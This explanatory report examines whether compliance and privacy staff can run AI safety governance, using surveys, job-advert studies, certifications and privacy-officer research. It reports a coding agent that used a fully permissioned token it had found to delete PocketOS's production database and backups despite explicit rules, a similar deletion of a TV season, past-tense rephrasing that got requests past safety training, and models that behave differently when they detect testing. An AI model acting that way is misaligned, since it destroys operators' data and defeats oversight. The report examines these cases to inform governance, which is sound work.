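# Can compliance professionals staff AI safety governance inside companies?

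## What compliance work is, and what AI safety governance asks for

Corporate compliance is the work of keeping a company within the law and its own rules. Its older subjects include bribery, securities trading, pollution and personal data. Many companies now make the same staff responsible for artificial intelligence too, often with a new certificate and an expanded job title. It is unclear whether people with this training can find, judge and stop serious AI risks, or whether they will mainly document that they checked for them.

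### An ordinary week in compliance

The compliance profession, broadly defined, includes several occupations. Compliance officers deal with laws and regulations of every kind. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Compliance Officers* counts 436,400 of them in 2025, about a third in government. Privacy officers are responsible for how a company handles personal data, and EU law requires some companies to appoint one, called a data protection officer. Privacy teams are small. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure IT systems, found a median privacy staff of five in its 2026 survey, down from eight a year earlier. Risk staff keep a register of what could go wrong, with an owner and a priority for each entry. Internal auditors check everyone else's work, and their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, describes this work as independent and objective. Companies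 often arrange these groups in a "three lines model", in which operating teams own their risks, a second group sets rules for those teams and checks their work, and internal audit reviews both.

Most of the work follows a cycle that begins with a rule. Under EU law, for example, a company may send personal data out of the Union only on certain legal grounds. A privacy officer turns that into a policy that no team may give customer or staff records to a foreign supplier until the privacy office has approved the contract. The policy then needs a control, which is a step in daily business that enforces it. The purchasing system might block payment to a new supplier until the approval is on file. Some months later, an analyst tests the control by pulling, say, 25 recent contracts and comparing the date of each approval with the date of the first transfer. Two fail, and the analyst logs them as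 exceptions, each with a person responsible and a deadline. The purchasing team gets a training session, and the head of compliance reports the number of open exceptions to senior management.

Compliance professionals also do a good deal of listening and investigating alongside this cycle. The task list for compliance managers on O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, includes running hotlines, serving as a confidential contact for employees, leading internal investigations and reporting violations to the authorities. The database also lists the ability to tell when something is wrong or likely to go wrong, which is close to what AI safety needs.

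The work looks much the same inside a company that builds the most capable AI. In a job advert for a compliance governance lead, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for someone to manage its compliance policies from drafting to employee sign-off, test controls, run training, resolve exceptions and report to leadership. Candidates need a background in compliance, risk, internal audit or a related field. Anthropic does not ask them for knowledge of machine learning, but the advert covers only the compliance function and does not show who tests the company's models.

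The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, has the resources and power to function, and works in practice. Its sample questions, which are "neither a checklist nor a formula", include whether the company has ever tracked a hotline report from start to finish. Several concern AI, such as whether controls exist to keep the technology to its intended purposes. But the guidance is about misconduct, and prosecutors can give a programme credit even when it fails to prevent an infraction, provided it put its effort where the risk was high. That is sensible when an employee has taken a bribe, but it fits less well where a single failure could do very great harm.

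### AI governance and AI safety governance

AI governance is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation decides how it builds, buys and uses AI. *Key Terms for AI Governance*, a glossary from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, defines the term more broadly to include laws and international practice. The IAPP also issues a certificate for people who work in AI governance, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). AI safety governance is the part of AI governance concerned with serious harm from an AI system's capabilities or behaviour, including misuse, accidents and loss of human control.

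Much of AI governance lies outside that part. Suppose a personnel department pastes employees' medical notes into a chatbot hosted in a country where the company has no legal basis for sending them. The company has broken the law even if every answer is correct and harmless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with guidance from over 100 experts, similarly covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out privacy, bias and copyright, which the previous edition covered.

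A safety risk can be just as remote from privacy law. In April 2026 an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental-management platform. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026) reports that the agent hit a credential problem during a routine task and deleted a storage volume, using a fully permissioned access token it had found in an unrelated place. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor. The lasting damage is less clear, because the entry lists significant data loss while *Cruce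 de cables* (Wicho, 2026), a Spanish account of what appears to be the same case, calls the loss temporary.

Nothing in these accounts points to an unlawful transfer, and the agent could have passed a review that checked only where personal data was going. If the database held personal data, EU law would treat the accidental destruction of that data as a breach, but the resulting duties would begin after the deletion. In a similar case in October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

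Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the company had configured the agent with "explicit safety rules", and that these and Cursor's own safeguards failed simultaneously. In compliance terms, PocketOS had a policy but no control, because a model given an instruction is still able to do what the instruction forbids. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion.

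### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

PocketOS was a deployer, a company that uses AI systems, usually bought from others, in its own work or products. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and the cloud provider Railway came between the two. Crane blamed both Anysphere and Railway, but Railway more. Boran thinks a good part of the fault was his own.

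Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) propose, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference, that responsibilities reflect each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond. Under this approach, a deployer is responsible mainly for permissions. PocketOS, for example, could not retrain Claude, but it could decide which tokens the agent could access and whether a person had to approve a deletion.

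A frontier developer controls the model itself and has to find out what it can do, including things no earlier model could. The developer also knows much that its customers do not; Bengio and colleagues list the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. A fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable.

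So the answer to the staffing question may differ between deployers and developers. A deployer's hazards often come from ordinary business processes, such as who can approve what and which system holds the only copy of some data, and compliance staff may know these better than anyone. A developer's hazards may come from model abilities that nobody has observed yet. But the two settings overlap. Frontier developers also have suppliers and privacy duties, and a deployer that gives an agent wide powers over its own systems has taken on an engineering problem, whatever the terms of its vendor contract.

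### The instruments

Compliance departments and safety specialists use different tools. A checklist is a fixed list of items that a reviewer confirms one by one, such as whether a supplier has signed a data-protection contract. An impact assessment is a questionnaire that a team completes before putting a system into use, recording the system's purpose, expected risks and safeguards. Privacy teams already use such questionnaires for personal data. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), a study from the IAPP and the company Credo AI, describes adding AI questions to these forms as a common approach.

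Hazard analysis, a method from engineering, works backwards from possible losses to the ways a system could cause them. An analyst at PocketOS would have started from the loss of the production data, listed the commands that could cause it, and asked who or what could issue each one. Some versions focus on harm that arises from interactions between the people and other parts of a system when no single part has broken.

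A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests in decisions about releasing a model. Interpreting the results takes some skill, because models can increasingly detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently from how they would in real use.

### Four tasks

AI safety governance is meaningful if it finds hazards, judges how serious they are, gets decisions changed, and keeps evidence that outsiders can check. These tasks are close to the components that Bengio and colleagues draw from the leading risk-management standards, which are identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. But they put more weight on decisions than those components do, because a company can write a mitigation plan and launch the product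 anyway. They also put more weight on outsiders, who may bear the harm and have little reason to take the company's word.

Finding a hazard means noticing how serious harm could happen before it does. Researchers did this when they showed that rephrasing a harmful request, for example in the past tense, could get it past a model's safety training. This failed at PocketOS, where a token with full permissions was left where the agent could find it, and nobody removed it in time.

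Severity is hard to judge because the convenient measures can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks (standard performance tests). A reviewer who relied on those scores would have wrongly rated them equally safe. Judging severity properly means also examining how models behave in real use, as another group of researchers did in a medical setting. They studied more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on the benchmarks.

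The best example of a changed decision comes from frontier developers, several of which added safeguards to new models before release in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By contrast, every step of the compliance cycle can work and still leave the danger unchanged. For example, a compliance manager might notice that an agent's token grants too much access, log it as an exception, name an owner and set a thirty-day deadline, but the agent still goes live on Monday with the same token.

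The last task, providing evidence, is the closest to what compliance staff already do. A deployer can do it by, say, having its engineers instruct an agent to delete a dummy database, confirm that the cloud service blocks the deletion, and keep the settings and the log so that an auditor can repeat the test. The agent's own explanation after the PocketOS incident is a poor substitute. It allegedly said that it "didn't verify" what its action would do, and Crane took this as showing that the safeguards had failed. They plainly had, but the explanation adds little evidence, because a language model generates such text after the event and it may not match whatever produced the action. An outsider could check a record of the commands and permissions instead.

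There are roughly three views on who should carry out these tasks. The first is that compliance professionals can do the work with some added training. The second is that giving it to them turns safety into symbolic compliance, or compliance theatre, meaning policies, offices and records that show attention to a law without changing the conduct the law was meant to change. The third is that companies should split the work between compliance staff and technical safety specialists.

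## How privacy officers came to hold AI governance roles

Privacy officers were getting AI work before the IAPP offered a certificate in it. In May 2023 the association's president, J. Trevor Hughes, said a survey of its members had found that responsibility for AI risk management or AI governance was already going to the privacy leader in over half of cases. Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance* (2023) reported his remarks in an article on the IAPP's new AI Governance Center, which was to train privacy professionals to lead AI governance.

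Many of the centre's advisers were also privacy professionals. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) reported that the chief privacy officers of Microsoft and Google were joining, and Tech Brew also listed the privacy chiefs of IBM and eBay, several academics and a privacy adviser from NIST, the US standards agency. In the IAPP's launch announcement, IBM's Christina Montgomery called privacy professionals "ideally suited to this challenge". The IAPP had a commercial interest in that being true, since it was about to sell its members a course. It represented 80,000 people in privacy and data protection, according to InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?*

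Hughes did say that his members had things to learn about algorithmic bias, fairness, discriminatory outcomes, content moderation and intellectual property. His list, as Tech Brew reported it, did not include misuse, accidents or loss of control. The gap the IAPP set out to fill in 2023 was therefore mostly in general AI governance, and only partly in AI safety governance.

### What the privacy office already had

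Privacy officers were an attractive choice largely because they already had a review process, and extending it to AI was much easier than setting up a second one. EU data protection law requires a company to assess a risky use of personal data before it begins, so by 2023 many privacy offices ran impact assessments, with staff to review them and a fixed point in each project for doing them. In a letter to members that year, the IAPP reported that among respondents designing an approach to AI governance, more than half were building it on top of a privacy programme and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

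IBM made its Chief Privacy Office responsible for AI, according to one of seven company case studies in a survey by Sentinella and colleagues for the IAPP and Credo AI. The office already had a system for tracking privacy impact assessments and compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it extended that system to cover AI. The office later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

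Privacy offices also had inventories, because the GDPR obliges most sizeable companies to record what personal data they process, for what purpose and who receives it. If a board asks where the company uses AI, that record is a good place to start, since a recruitment tool or a customer chatbot will probably be in it. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS is easier to miss, because engineers may install it to work on software without thinking of it as processing personal data.

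Lack of money was another reason privacy officers took on AI governance. Among surveyed organisations where the privacy function led AI governance, 66% had a budget of less than $100,000 for it, which would barely pay for one experienced specialist in the United States. A privacy office already had salaried staff, assessment software and a line in the annual budget, so a company could start an AI governance programme there with little extra funding.

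Legal deadlines also helped. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 with heavy fines, and companies spent the preceding years preparing for it. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams worked together on this and saw early on that the company would need a framework for AI. The company merged their work into one AI governance programme in 2022. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice, in 2018, that more advanced analytics and machine learning could have legal consequences. It brought in the IT department, and together they wrote a set of AI principles in 2019. The EU AI Act of 2024 then set further deadlines, and privacy staff already had experience preparing for this kind of law.

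Chance and office politics played some part. Sentinella and colleagues observe that at Randstad, the first department to raise AI governance with senior management became responsible for it. When Randstad's chief technology officer left, the programme shifted from IT towards privacy and compliance. The report also suggests that executives tend to put AI governance in whichever department under their control is easiest. A company could assign the role for any of these reasons without asking whether its privacy staff could recognise a dangerous system.

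This history fits companies that deploy AI better than those that develop it. At Cohere, a start-up that builds AI models for businesses, AI governance is led by a Responsible Machine Learning team that includes specialists in model safety and AI security alongside legal, policy and compliance staff. IBM, which both develops and uses AI, did start from its privacy office, but it had to add technical specialists.

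### The AIGP and its rivals

The IAPP built its AIGP certificate quickly. It published the body of knowledge, an outline of what the exam would cover, in June 2023, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP* (2023). Online training followed in October. IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) announced the course and its first corporate supporters, including IBM, Microsoft, Pfizer and Vodafone. By the time the exam opened in 2024, over 4,000 people had signed up for the training, according to the IAPP.

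Sales have since passed 10,000, a milestone that Casovan, Brown and Ibeji mark in the IAPP video discussion *AI governance professionals*. Both numbers count training courses sold, and they are a poor guide to how many people hold the certificate. Some buyers never sit the exam or do not pass it, and other candidates may study on their own.

The AIGP appeals to candidates partly because it is easy to enter. Training Camp, which sells exam preparation, points out that candidates need no earlier certificate. It recommends the AIGP to people in privacy, compliance, legal, risk or audit whose employers are adopting AI faster than their policies can keep up. The company has an interest in promoting the certificate, but its description of the candidates matches the IAPP's.

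ISACA competes for many of the same people. It offers certificates in AI audit, AI security management and, more recently, Advanced in AI Risk. The risk certificate is for staff in audit, risk, security, privacy and compliance, according to Sims in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*. ISACA supported the launch with a 2026 poll in which 59% of professionals in these fields did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. That question is closer to safety than anything in Hughes's 2023 list, and a company can answer it by running a test.

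Another route is through ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. The main certificate goes to the company, after an outside auditor checks that it has the policies, roles and risk procedures the standard requires and follows them. Individuals can take courses to become auditors, which suits people who have audited information security, where companies have used similar standards for years. However, the auditor judges the management system, so a company can pass without anyone outside it having tested a particular model for dangerous behaviour.

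Privacy professionals seem to earn more when they also take on AI governance. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), based on a spring 2025 survey of more than 1,600 people, gives median earnings of about $169,700 for those who worked in both fields, $151,800 for those only in AI governance, and $123,000 for those only in privacy. Some of the difference may come from seniority, since a company is more likely to give the extra duty to the head of privacy than to an analyst.

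### Who holds the duties

The best-documented figures on which functions handle AI governance come from the IAPP and Credo AI survey, which drew 671 responses from 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. Some 77% of respondents said their organisations were working on AI governance. The survey asked which function had primary responsibility for it and which others would also be involved.

| Function | Has primary responsibility | Will take on additional involvement |
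|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% |
| IT | 17% | 52% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% |
| Security | 5% | 53% |

Privacy tied with legal and compliance as the function that most often led AI governance, but it did so in fewer than a quarter of organisations. Much more often, it was one of several contributors. Together, privacy, legal and the two compliance functions led in half of organisations, so in that broader sense the compliance profession had taken over a large part of the work.

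Most organisations were staffing AI governance with people they already had. Only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. The share was also 8% where privacy led AI governance, but 36% where product development led it. Sentinella and colleagues think this may mean that organisations were drawing staff from related departments. Still, only 10 of the 671 respondents expected to need no more AI governance staff in the following year.

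The obstacles that respondents to the survey named most often, at 49% each, were a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies and a lack of understanding within the organisation of its compliance obligations. Another 37% said they had too few resources for the governance work required, and 35% said AI governance had no voice at senior levels. On a separate question, 64% called their AI governance budget insufficient. The most common complaint about reporting on the work, at 61%, was a lack of tangible metrics. Only 13% named a lack of professional training or certification as an obstacle. The answers do not show whether the governance staff themselves were the ones who did not understand the technology, but if they were, few respondents seem to have thought certification was what they lacked.

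These numbers come from the IAPP's annual governance survey and need some discounting. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes the following year's edition, which sought answers from the association's own members. In the separate pay survey, at least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate. People who belong to a privacy association are likely to work where the privacy office is strong, and they may not know what the engineers are doing, so the share of all companies where privacy leads AI governance could well be lower than 22%. The survey is also more than two years old and predates both the AI Act's entry into force and the spread of AI agents through ordinary businesses.

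*Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties beyond privacy. It also found that 55% of privacy functions were directly responsible for AI governance, and that 69% of chief privacy officers had some duty to oversee AI. These higher figures are compatible with the 22%, because a privacy office can be responsible for part of the work while another department leads it.

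AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, reports that privacy has primary responsibility for AI governance at 67% of companies in IAPP research. That figure is harder to accept. In the 2024 survey, 67% was the share of respondents in privacy-led organisations who felt confident of complying with the AI Act, so AdExchanger may have confused the two. The same article quotes Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, as saying "There isn't a consistent model yet", which matches the table above much better.

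In 2026, the IAPP surveyed its community again, asking nearly 600 people to choose their top three risks to the governance of digital technology from a list of 22. In IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), a one-page ranking from that survey, the most common choice, at 24%, was that politicians were giving governance and compliance a lower priority. A lack of budget and resources for governance staff and tools was chosen by 20%. The ranking does not cover who holds AI duties, so it does not update the 2024 figures on that point.

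### What employers ask for

Job adverts provide evidence that does not depend on who answers a privacy association's questionnaire. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, collected 2,254 US adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related search term in the title and an explicit privacy duty in the description. They then used one program to search the text for certificates, skills, laws and mentions of AI, and another to group adverts with similar wording.

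The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of the adverts, and 68 job titles, about 6%, contained "AI". Employers had often extended an existing title, for example from "Global Privacy Counsel" to "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". They named the AIGP certificate 16 times. They named the Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP), the IAPP's much older privacy certificate, 373 times, and CISSP, a general security certificate, 145 times.

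Employers asked for some technical background, but not much hands-on skill. The adverts mentioned computer science and related engineering subjects 227 times, more than any other field of study, and 599 adverts mentioned cloud computing platforms. But only 96 adverts, fewer than one in ten, mentioned the programming language Python, while communication skills had 1,030 mentions. The most common job title was Privacy Counsel, a lawyer's job, with 59 adverts, compared with 28 for Privacy Engineer.

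The 51% may overstate how many of the jobs involve overseeing AI, because a description can also contain the words "artificial intelligence" when the employer sells AI products and says so in its opening paragraph. The grouping of the adverts also gives some reason for caution. The two largest groups, which together hold 38% of the adverts, concern general security compliance and healthcare privacy, and AI is not among the words that characterise either. AI is prominent in three smaller groups, on monitoring AI models, data governance and legal advice on AI products, which together make up about a tenth. Yener and colleagues take this spread as a sign that AI duties are entering many kinds of privacy job, but it would look much the same if most of those duties were minor.

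The 68 titles may partly reflect the choice of search terms, because one of them, "data privacy and ai governance", would have brought in adverts with AI in the title.

On the other hand, the study left out AI governance jobs advertised without reference to privacy, where employers are most likely to ask for an AIGP. The certificate was also little more than a year old in summer 2025. The 16 mentions therefore show that employers rarely mentioned it when advertising for privacy staff at that time, but not how much it counted elsewhere. Yener and colleagues add that they had no adverts from other professions for comparison, so AI may be just as common in those. They also note that an advert shows what an employer wanted, not whom it hired or what that person went on to do.

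### Large firms and smaller teams

More recent evidence comes from the security profession. In October 2026 the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published figures on who is accountable for AI governance in companies of different sizes. In firms with annual revenue of at least $10 billion, the accountable executive was most often a chief AI officer, though in only 22% of cases (Coker, 2026, *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*). The chief information security officer was accountable in 7% of these firms, compared with 26% of firms with revenue under $1 billion. Between 14% and 19% of organisations in each size group reported that no single executive was accountable.

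Coker gives no figure for chief privacy officers, so the findings do not show whether they have become less likely to hold AI governance roles since 2024. The findings suggest that the largest companies have begun to create separate AI posts at the top but still tend to combine jobs further down. Of the largest firms, 65% have a head of AI security, but 47% combine the job with another leadership role and only 18% have a dedicated position. Boards have been slower to change, and in every size group 43% to 48% of organisations had no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

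The privacy teams that took on AI have been shrinking, according to ISACA's annual survey. Different people answer it each year, so part of the drop in median team size could come from a change in who responded. But half of respondents to the 2026 survey also expected their privacy budget to fall in the next 12 months, while 22% expected it to rise.

The shortage is worst in technical work. ISACA found that technical expertise was the most common skills gap, named by 54%. IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* reports that 47% of respondents said technical privacy roles were understaffed, compared with 37% for legal and compliance roles. This matters for AI safety because a team of five that loses its only engineer can still complete an impact assessment, but may have nobody left who can check whether an agent's access token allows it to delete a database.

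### Eight types of work

By 2026 the IAPP itself was describing AI governance as work for many occupations. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which the association published on 30 September, aims to define who counts as an AI governance professional. Her team used the IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026, outside research on AI assurance (the independent checking of AI systems), and public job profiles from January to July 2026 that explicitly called for AI governance work. They sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The framework covers executives accountable for AI in one part and professional roles in another, using a template that the EU's cybersecurity agency developed for security jobs.

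Casovan concludes that the work "is not limited to one person or role". She also warns that product, legal, engineering and policy teams duplicate effort or work at cross purposes when their duties overlap without a clear division. A privacy officer with an AIGP might reasonably claim the legal and policy work, and perhaps risk and governance. It is harder for them to claim the technical work, or assurance that involves testing a system and not just reading its documentation.

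The framework describes the job market, largely from what employers and IAPP members reported. If companies have been asking for the wrong skills, it will repeat that mistake. It also does not yet define how skilled a person must be at each type of work. Casovan hopes later versions will link the roles to a European competence standard or to particular courses, but she thinks the market has to mature first.

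## The case that compliance professionals can do the work

If AI mostly goes wrong in ways that companies already understand, companies most need people who make sure that someone deals with known problems, and compliance staff do this for a living. Hughes made part of this case to British parliamentarians in March 2025. According to APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025), a record of the meeting from Parliament's all-party group on AI, he said that AI systems raise "legacy" issues, such as privacy, intellectual property and consumer safety, which existing laws already cover. He also named some new ones, including algorithmic discrimination and the transparency of automated decisions.

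The PocketOS deletion fits this view. Security teams warned about access tokens with excessive permissions long before AI agents existed, so preventing the loss required no new discovery about AI.

Hughes gave no figures for how much harm comes from old problems and how much from new ones. The claim is more plausible for deployers than for frontier developers, whose models may have abilities that nobody has observed yet.

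### From known failures to a profession

A known problem can survive for years in a company if fixing it is nobody's job. Compliance training teaches people to give the problem an owner and a deadline, and to follow up until it is fixed. Houlihan applies this to AI in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, an opinion piece that the IAPP published in November 2026. He works for IDA Ireland, which helps foreign companies set up in Ireland. He wants each use of AI to have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence for its approval. For agents, he wants companies to define permissions, monitor what the agent does, and give someone the "authority and ability to stop an action". He also notes that a purchasing review may be of little use for judging the risks if the supplier later adds an AI feature, so somebody has to decide when to repeat it.

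None of this requires much knowledge of how a model works internally, although whoever checks an agent's permissions needs to be able to read the settings.

Compliance departments also already have many of the tools, such as the impact assessments and data inventories that privacy offices built for the GDPR. Janine McKelvey, who is responsible for data, AI and security law at the telecoms company BT, told the same parliamentary meeting that BT has reused both for AI and added questions about human rights and ethics. Her team has more compliance and assurance people than lawyers. Privacy offices have incident procedures too, because the GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a serious data breach to the regulator. Staff who have been through a few breaches have practised deciding quickly how bad an incident is and who needs to know.

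Some of these offices can also reach the people who make decisions. At Mastercard, any AI project that might be high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. Sentinella and colleagues describe a more technical arrangement at TELUS, a Canadian communications company. Its Data & Trust Office runs a "Purple Team", open to any employee, that attacks the company's AI tools before release to find weaknesses and suggest fixes. This is much closer to safety testing than a questionnaire is. However, the case study includes no example of a hazard the team found or a release it delayed, so it is hard to tell how well the arrangement works.

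The last step in the argument is that a profession can do things that scattered employees cannot. In its case for professionalising AI governance, the IAPP lists a shared body of knowledge, credentials, recognition from regulators, and codes of conduct. These could help with safety. For example, an officer whose manager wants to skip a review can point to what other companies do, and may hear about a failure elsewhere before the same thing happens at their own company.

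The IAPP also argues from its own history that companies should start early. Demand for privacy staff jumped once regulators began requiring companies to designate qualified people, and many companies were still catching up long after the GDPR took effect. Hughes said the association had taken 25 years to grow from fewer than 300 members to 88,000, and that this was still too few for data protection alone.

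The people who make this argument are fairly modest about what one person can know. The IAPP calls the use of existing professionals "only a partial solution", and Hughes said that someone expert in cybersecurity, data protection, discrimination, consumer protection and safety would be a "unicorn". The sensible version of the view is therefore that a compliance officer can recognise a problem, bring in the right expert and make sure the company acts on the answer. McKelvey wants universities to produce graduates who can do the first two. She also said that lawyers who can interpret a law cannot necessarily help engineers turn it into operational requirements. This approach depends heavily on the officer knowing enough to notice when an expert is needed.

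### What privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan

The best evidence for this view comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, who spent years asking corporate privacy officers how they worked. In their US article, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they note that nobody had done a sustained study of how companies manage privacy since 1994. At that time, they later told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, low-level managers without influence handled privacy. Companies had almost no policies in some important areas, and employees ignored many of the existing ones.

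The early US research drew on chief privacy officers at nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013) extended the work to Germany, Spain and France, bringing the total to more than 60 interviews. They later added the United Kingdom and passed 100, including interviews with regulators and engineers. They found the privacy officers by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, advocacy groups, journalists and others which ones the field regarded as leaders. Most of those named worked at large companies. The initial interviews, between 2008 and 2012, lasted roughly 90 to 135 minutes. The researchers also read organisation charts and process documents, and talked to the managers and engineers who had to carry out the policies.

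The American officers had a good deal of power. They belonged to senior management and spent about half their time with people outside the company, such as regulators, advocates and other privacy officers. Several also had large internal networks. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their own business units, where they could raise a problem while a product was still being designed. Junior members of these networks mainly spotted issues and passed them to specialists, which is the role compliance staff would have under the modest version of the IAPP's argument.

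The leading German companies worked in much the same way, which surprised the researchers because German and American privacy law are so different. In Spain, central legal staff did most of the privacy work, and in France, attention to privacy varied by company. Firms in both countries concentrated on formal requirements such as registering their databases. British privacy leads came from lower levels of management. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that firms in all three countries were moving towards the German and American model but were still some way from it.

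Bamberger and Mulligan open their book with a company whose decisions seem to have changed. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later the company fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. Privacy law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and resources and had started a human rights programme. Bamberger and Mulligan credit these staff and structures with the change. They may be right, but Yahoo had also faced a congressional hearing and lawsuits over the Shi Tao case, and its executives may have wanted to avoid a repeat whatever their privacy staff advised.

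### Why broad duties may produce stronger staff

Bamberger and Mulligan argue that vague rules can give compliance staff more power than detailed ones, even though detailed rules let staff point to the exact rule that a project would break. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices privacy mainly through a general ban on "unfair and deceptive" practices. From 1995 it gradually clarified what this phrase meant through workshops, reports and enforcement cases. A company could follow every written privacy rule and still get into trouble, so it needed someone who could judge what regulators and customers would soon consider unacceptable. Executives generally could not make that judgement themselves and deferred to the privacy officer. One officer recalled that the bosses had asked for a wonderful privacy programme and added "you tell us what that means".

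French and Spanish companies, by contrast, faced detailed requirements for registering databases and using data. The regulator largely worked out what privacy required, and the company mainly needed someone to meet the formalities. Bamberger and Mulligan's 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground* reports that the countries with more ambiguous regulation had the strongest privacy management.

Professional networks helped officers use this freedom. Privacy rules were vague, so officers asked each other what good practice looked like, at conferences and through associations including the IAPP. This was cheap, which mattered to officers with small budgets. One American officer said there was no chance of getting $500,000 to research a single privacy question, and relied on what companies with strong programmes were willing to share. Companies shared freely because they did not compete on privacy. German,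 French and Spanish officers also used the networks to copy the American model of the job.

Ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation, since the countries differ in many other ways. German law is considerably more detailed than the FTC's general ban, protects data protection officers' jobs, and gives them direct access to the board. German employees also have works councils, elected bodies with legal rights inside the company, which press management about privacy at work. German law had required data protection officers for decades, but even with these protections, the leading ones gained much of their power only after well-publicised breaches and penalties made executives worry about reputation.

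If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, a broad legal duty to prevent serious harm from AI would do more to create capable staff than requiring companies to file a long list of documents. But they studied how companies organise and think about privacy, and they say they did not design the research to measure how well any company protects people's data. Their work is good evidence that compliance staff can gain influence over design decisions, but much weaker evidence that this makes customers safer. Statistical studies of compliance programmes are better suited to testing whether customers are safer.

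### What the 67% figure measures

Supporters of a leading role for privacy staff can cite the 2024 IAPP and Credo AI survey. In it, 67% of respondents whose privacy function led AI governance were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act, compared with 52% of all respondents. Sentinella and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant.

The higher confidence at privacy-led organisations may not have much to do with privacy staff, though. Confidence also tended to be higher in larger companies, and it reached 71% among organisations that used AI to personalise what customers see. Respondents could answer that the Act did not apply to them, and those who did seem to count towards the 52%. If privacy-led organisations were more often subject to the Act, that alone would raise their figure.

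People who work in privacy are also often confident about compliance, depending on how the question is put. In the same year's privacy survey from Jones and colleagues, nine in ten respondents were at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy programme. In ISACA's 2026 survey, 46% were very or completely confident that their privacy team could comply with new laws. CIO Dive reports that in another IAPP study, on EU digital laws in general, slightly more than half of respondents were only somewhat confident and nearly a quarter were not confident. The 67% combines "somewhat" and "totally" confident respondents, so many of them could have doubts.

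Bamberger and Mulligan found a further problem with such answers. German officers consistently said that they could comply with privacy law and did, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was sometimes impossible. A French officer who had worked in the other countries thought that compliance had come to mean something like running a good ethics programme for the Germans, while the others took it to mean meeting every formal requirement. The Germans' confidence therefore does not show that they broke the law less often, and an American and a Spaniard who both ticked "somewhat confident" in the IAPP survey may have been describing different situations.

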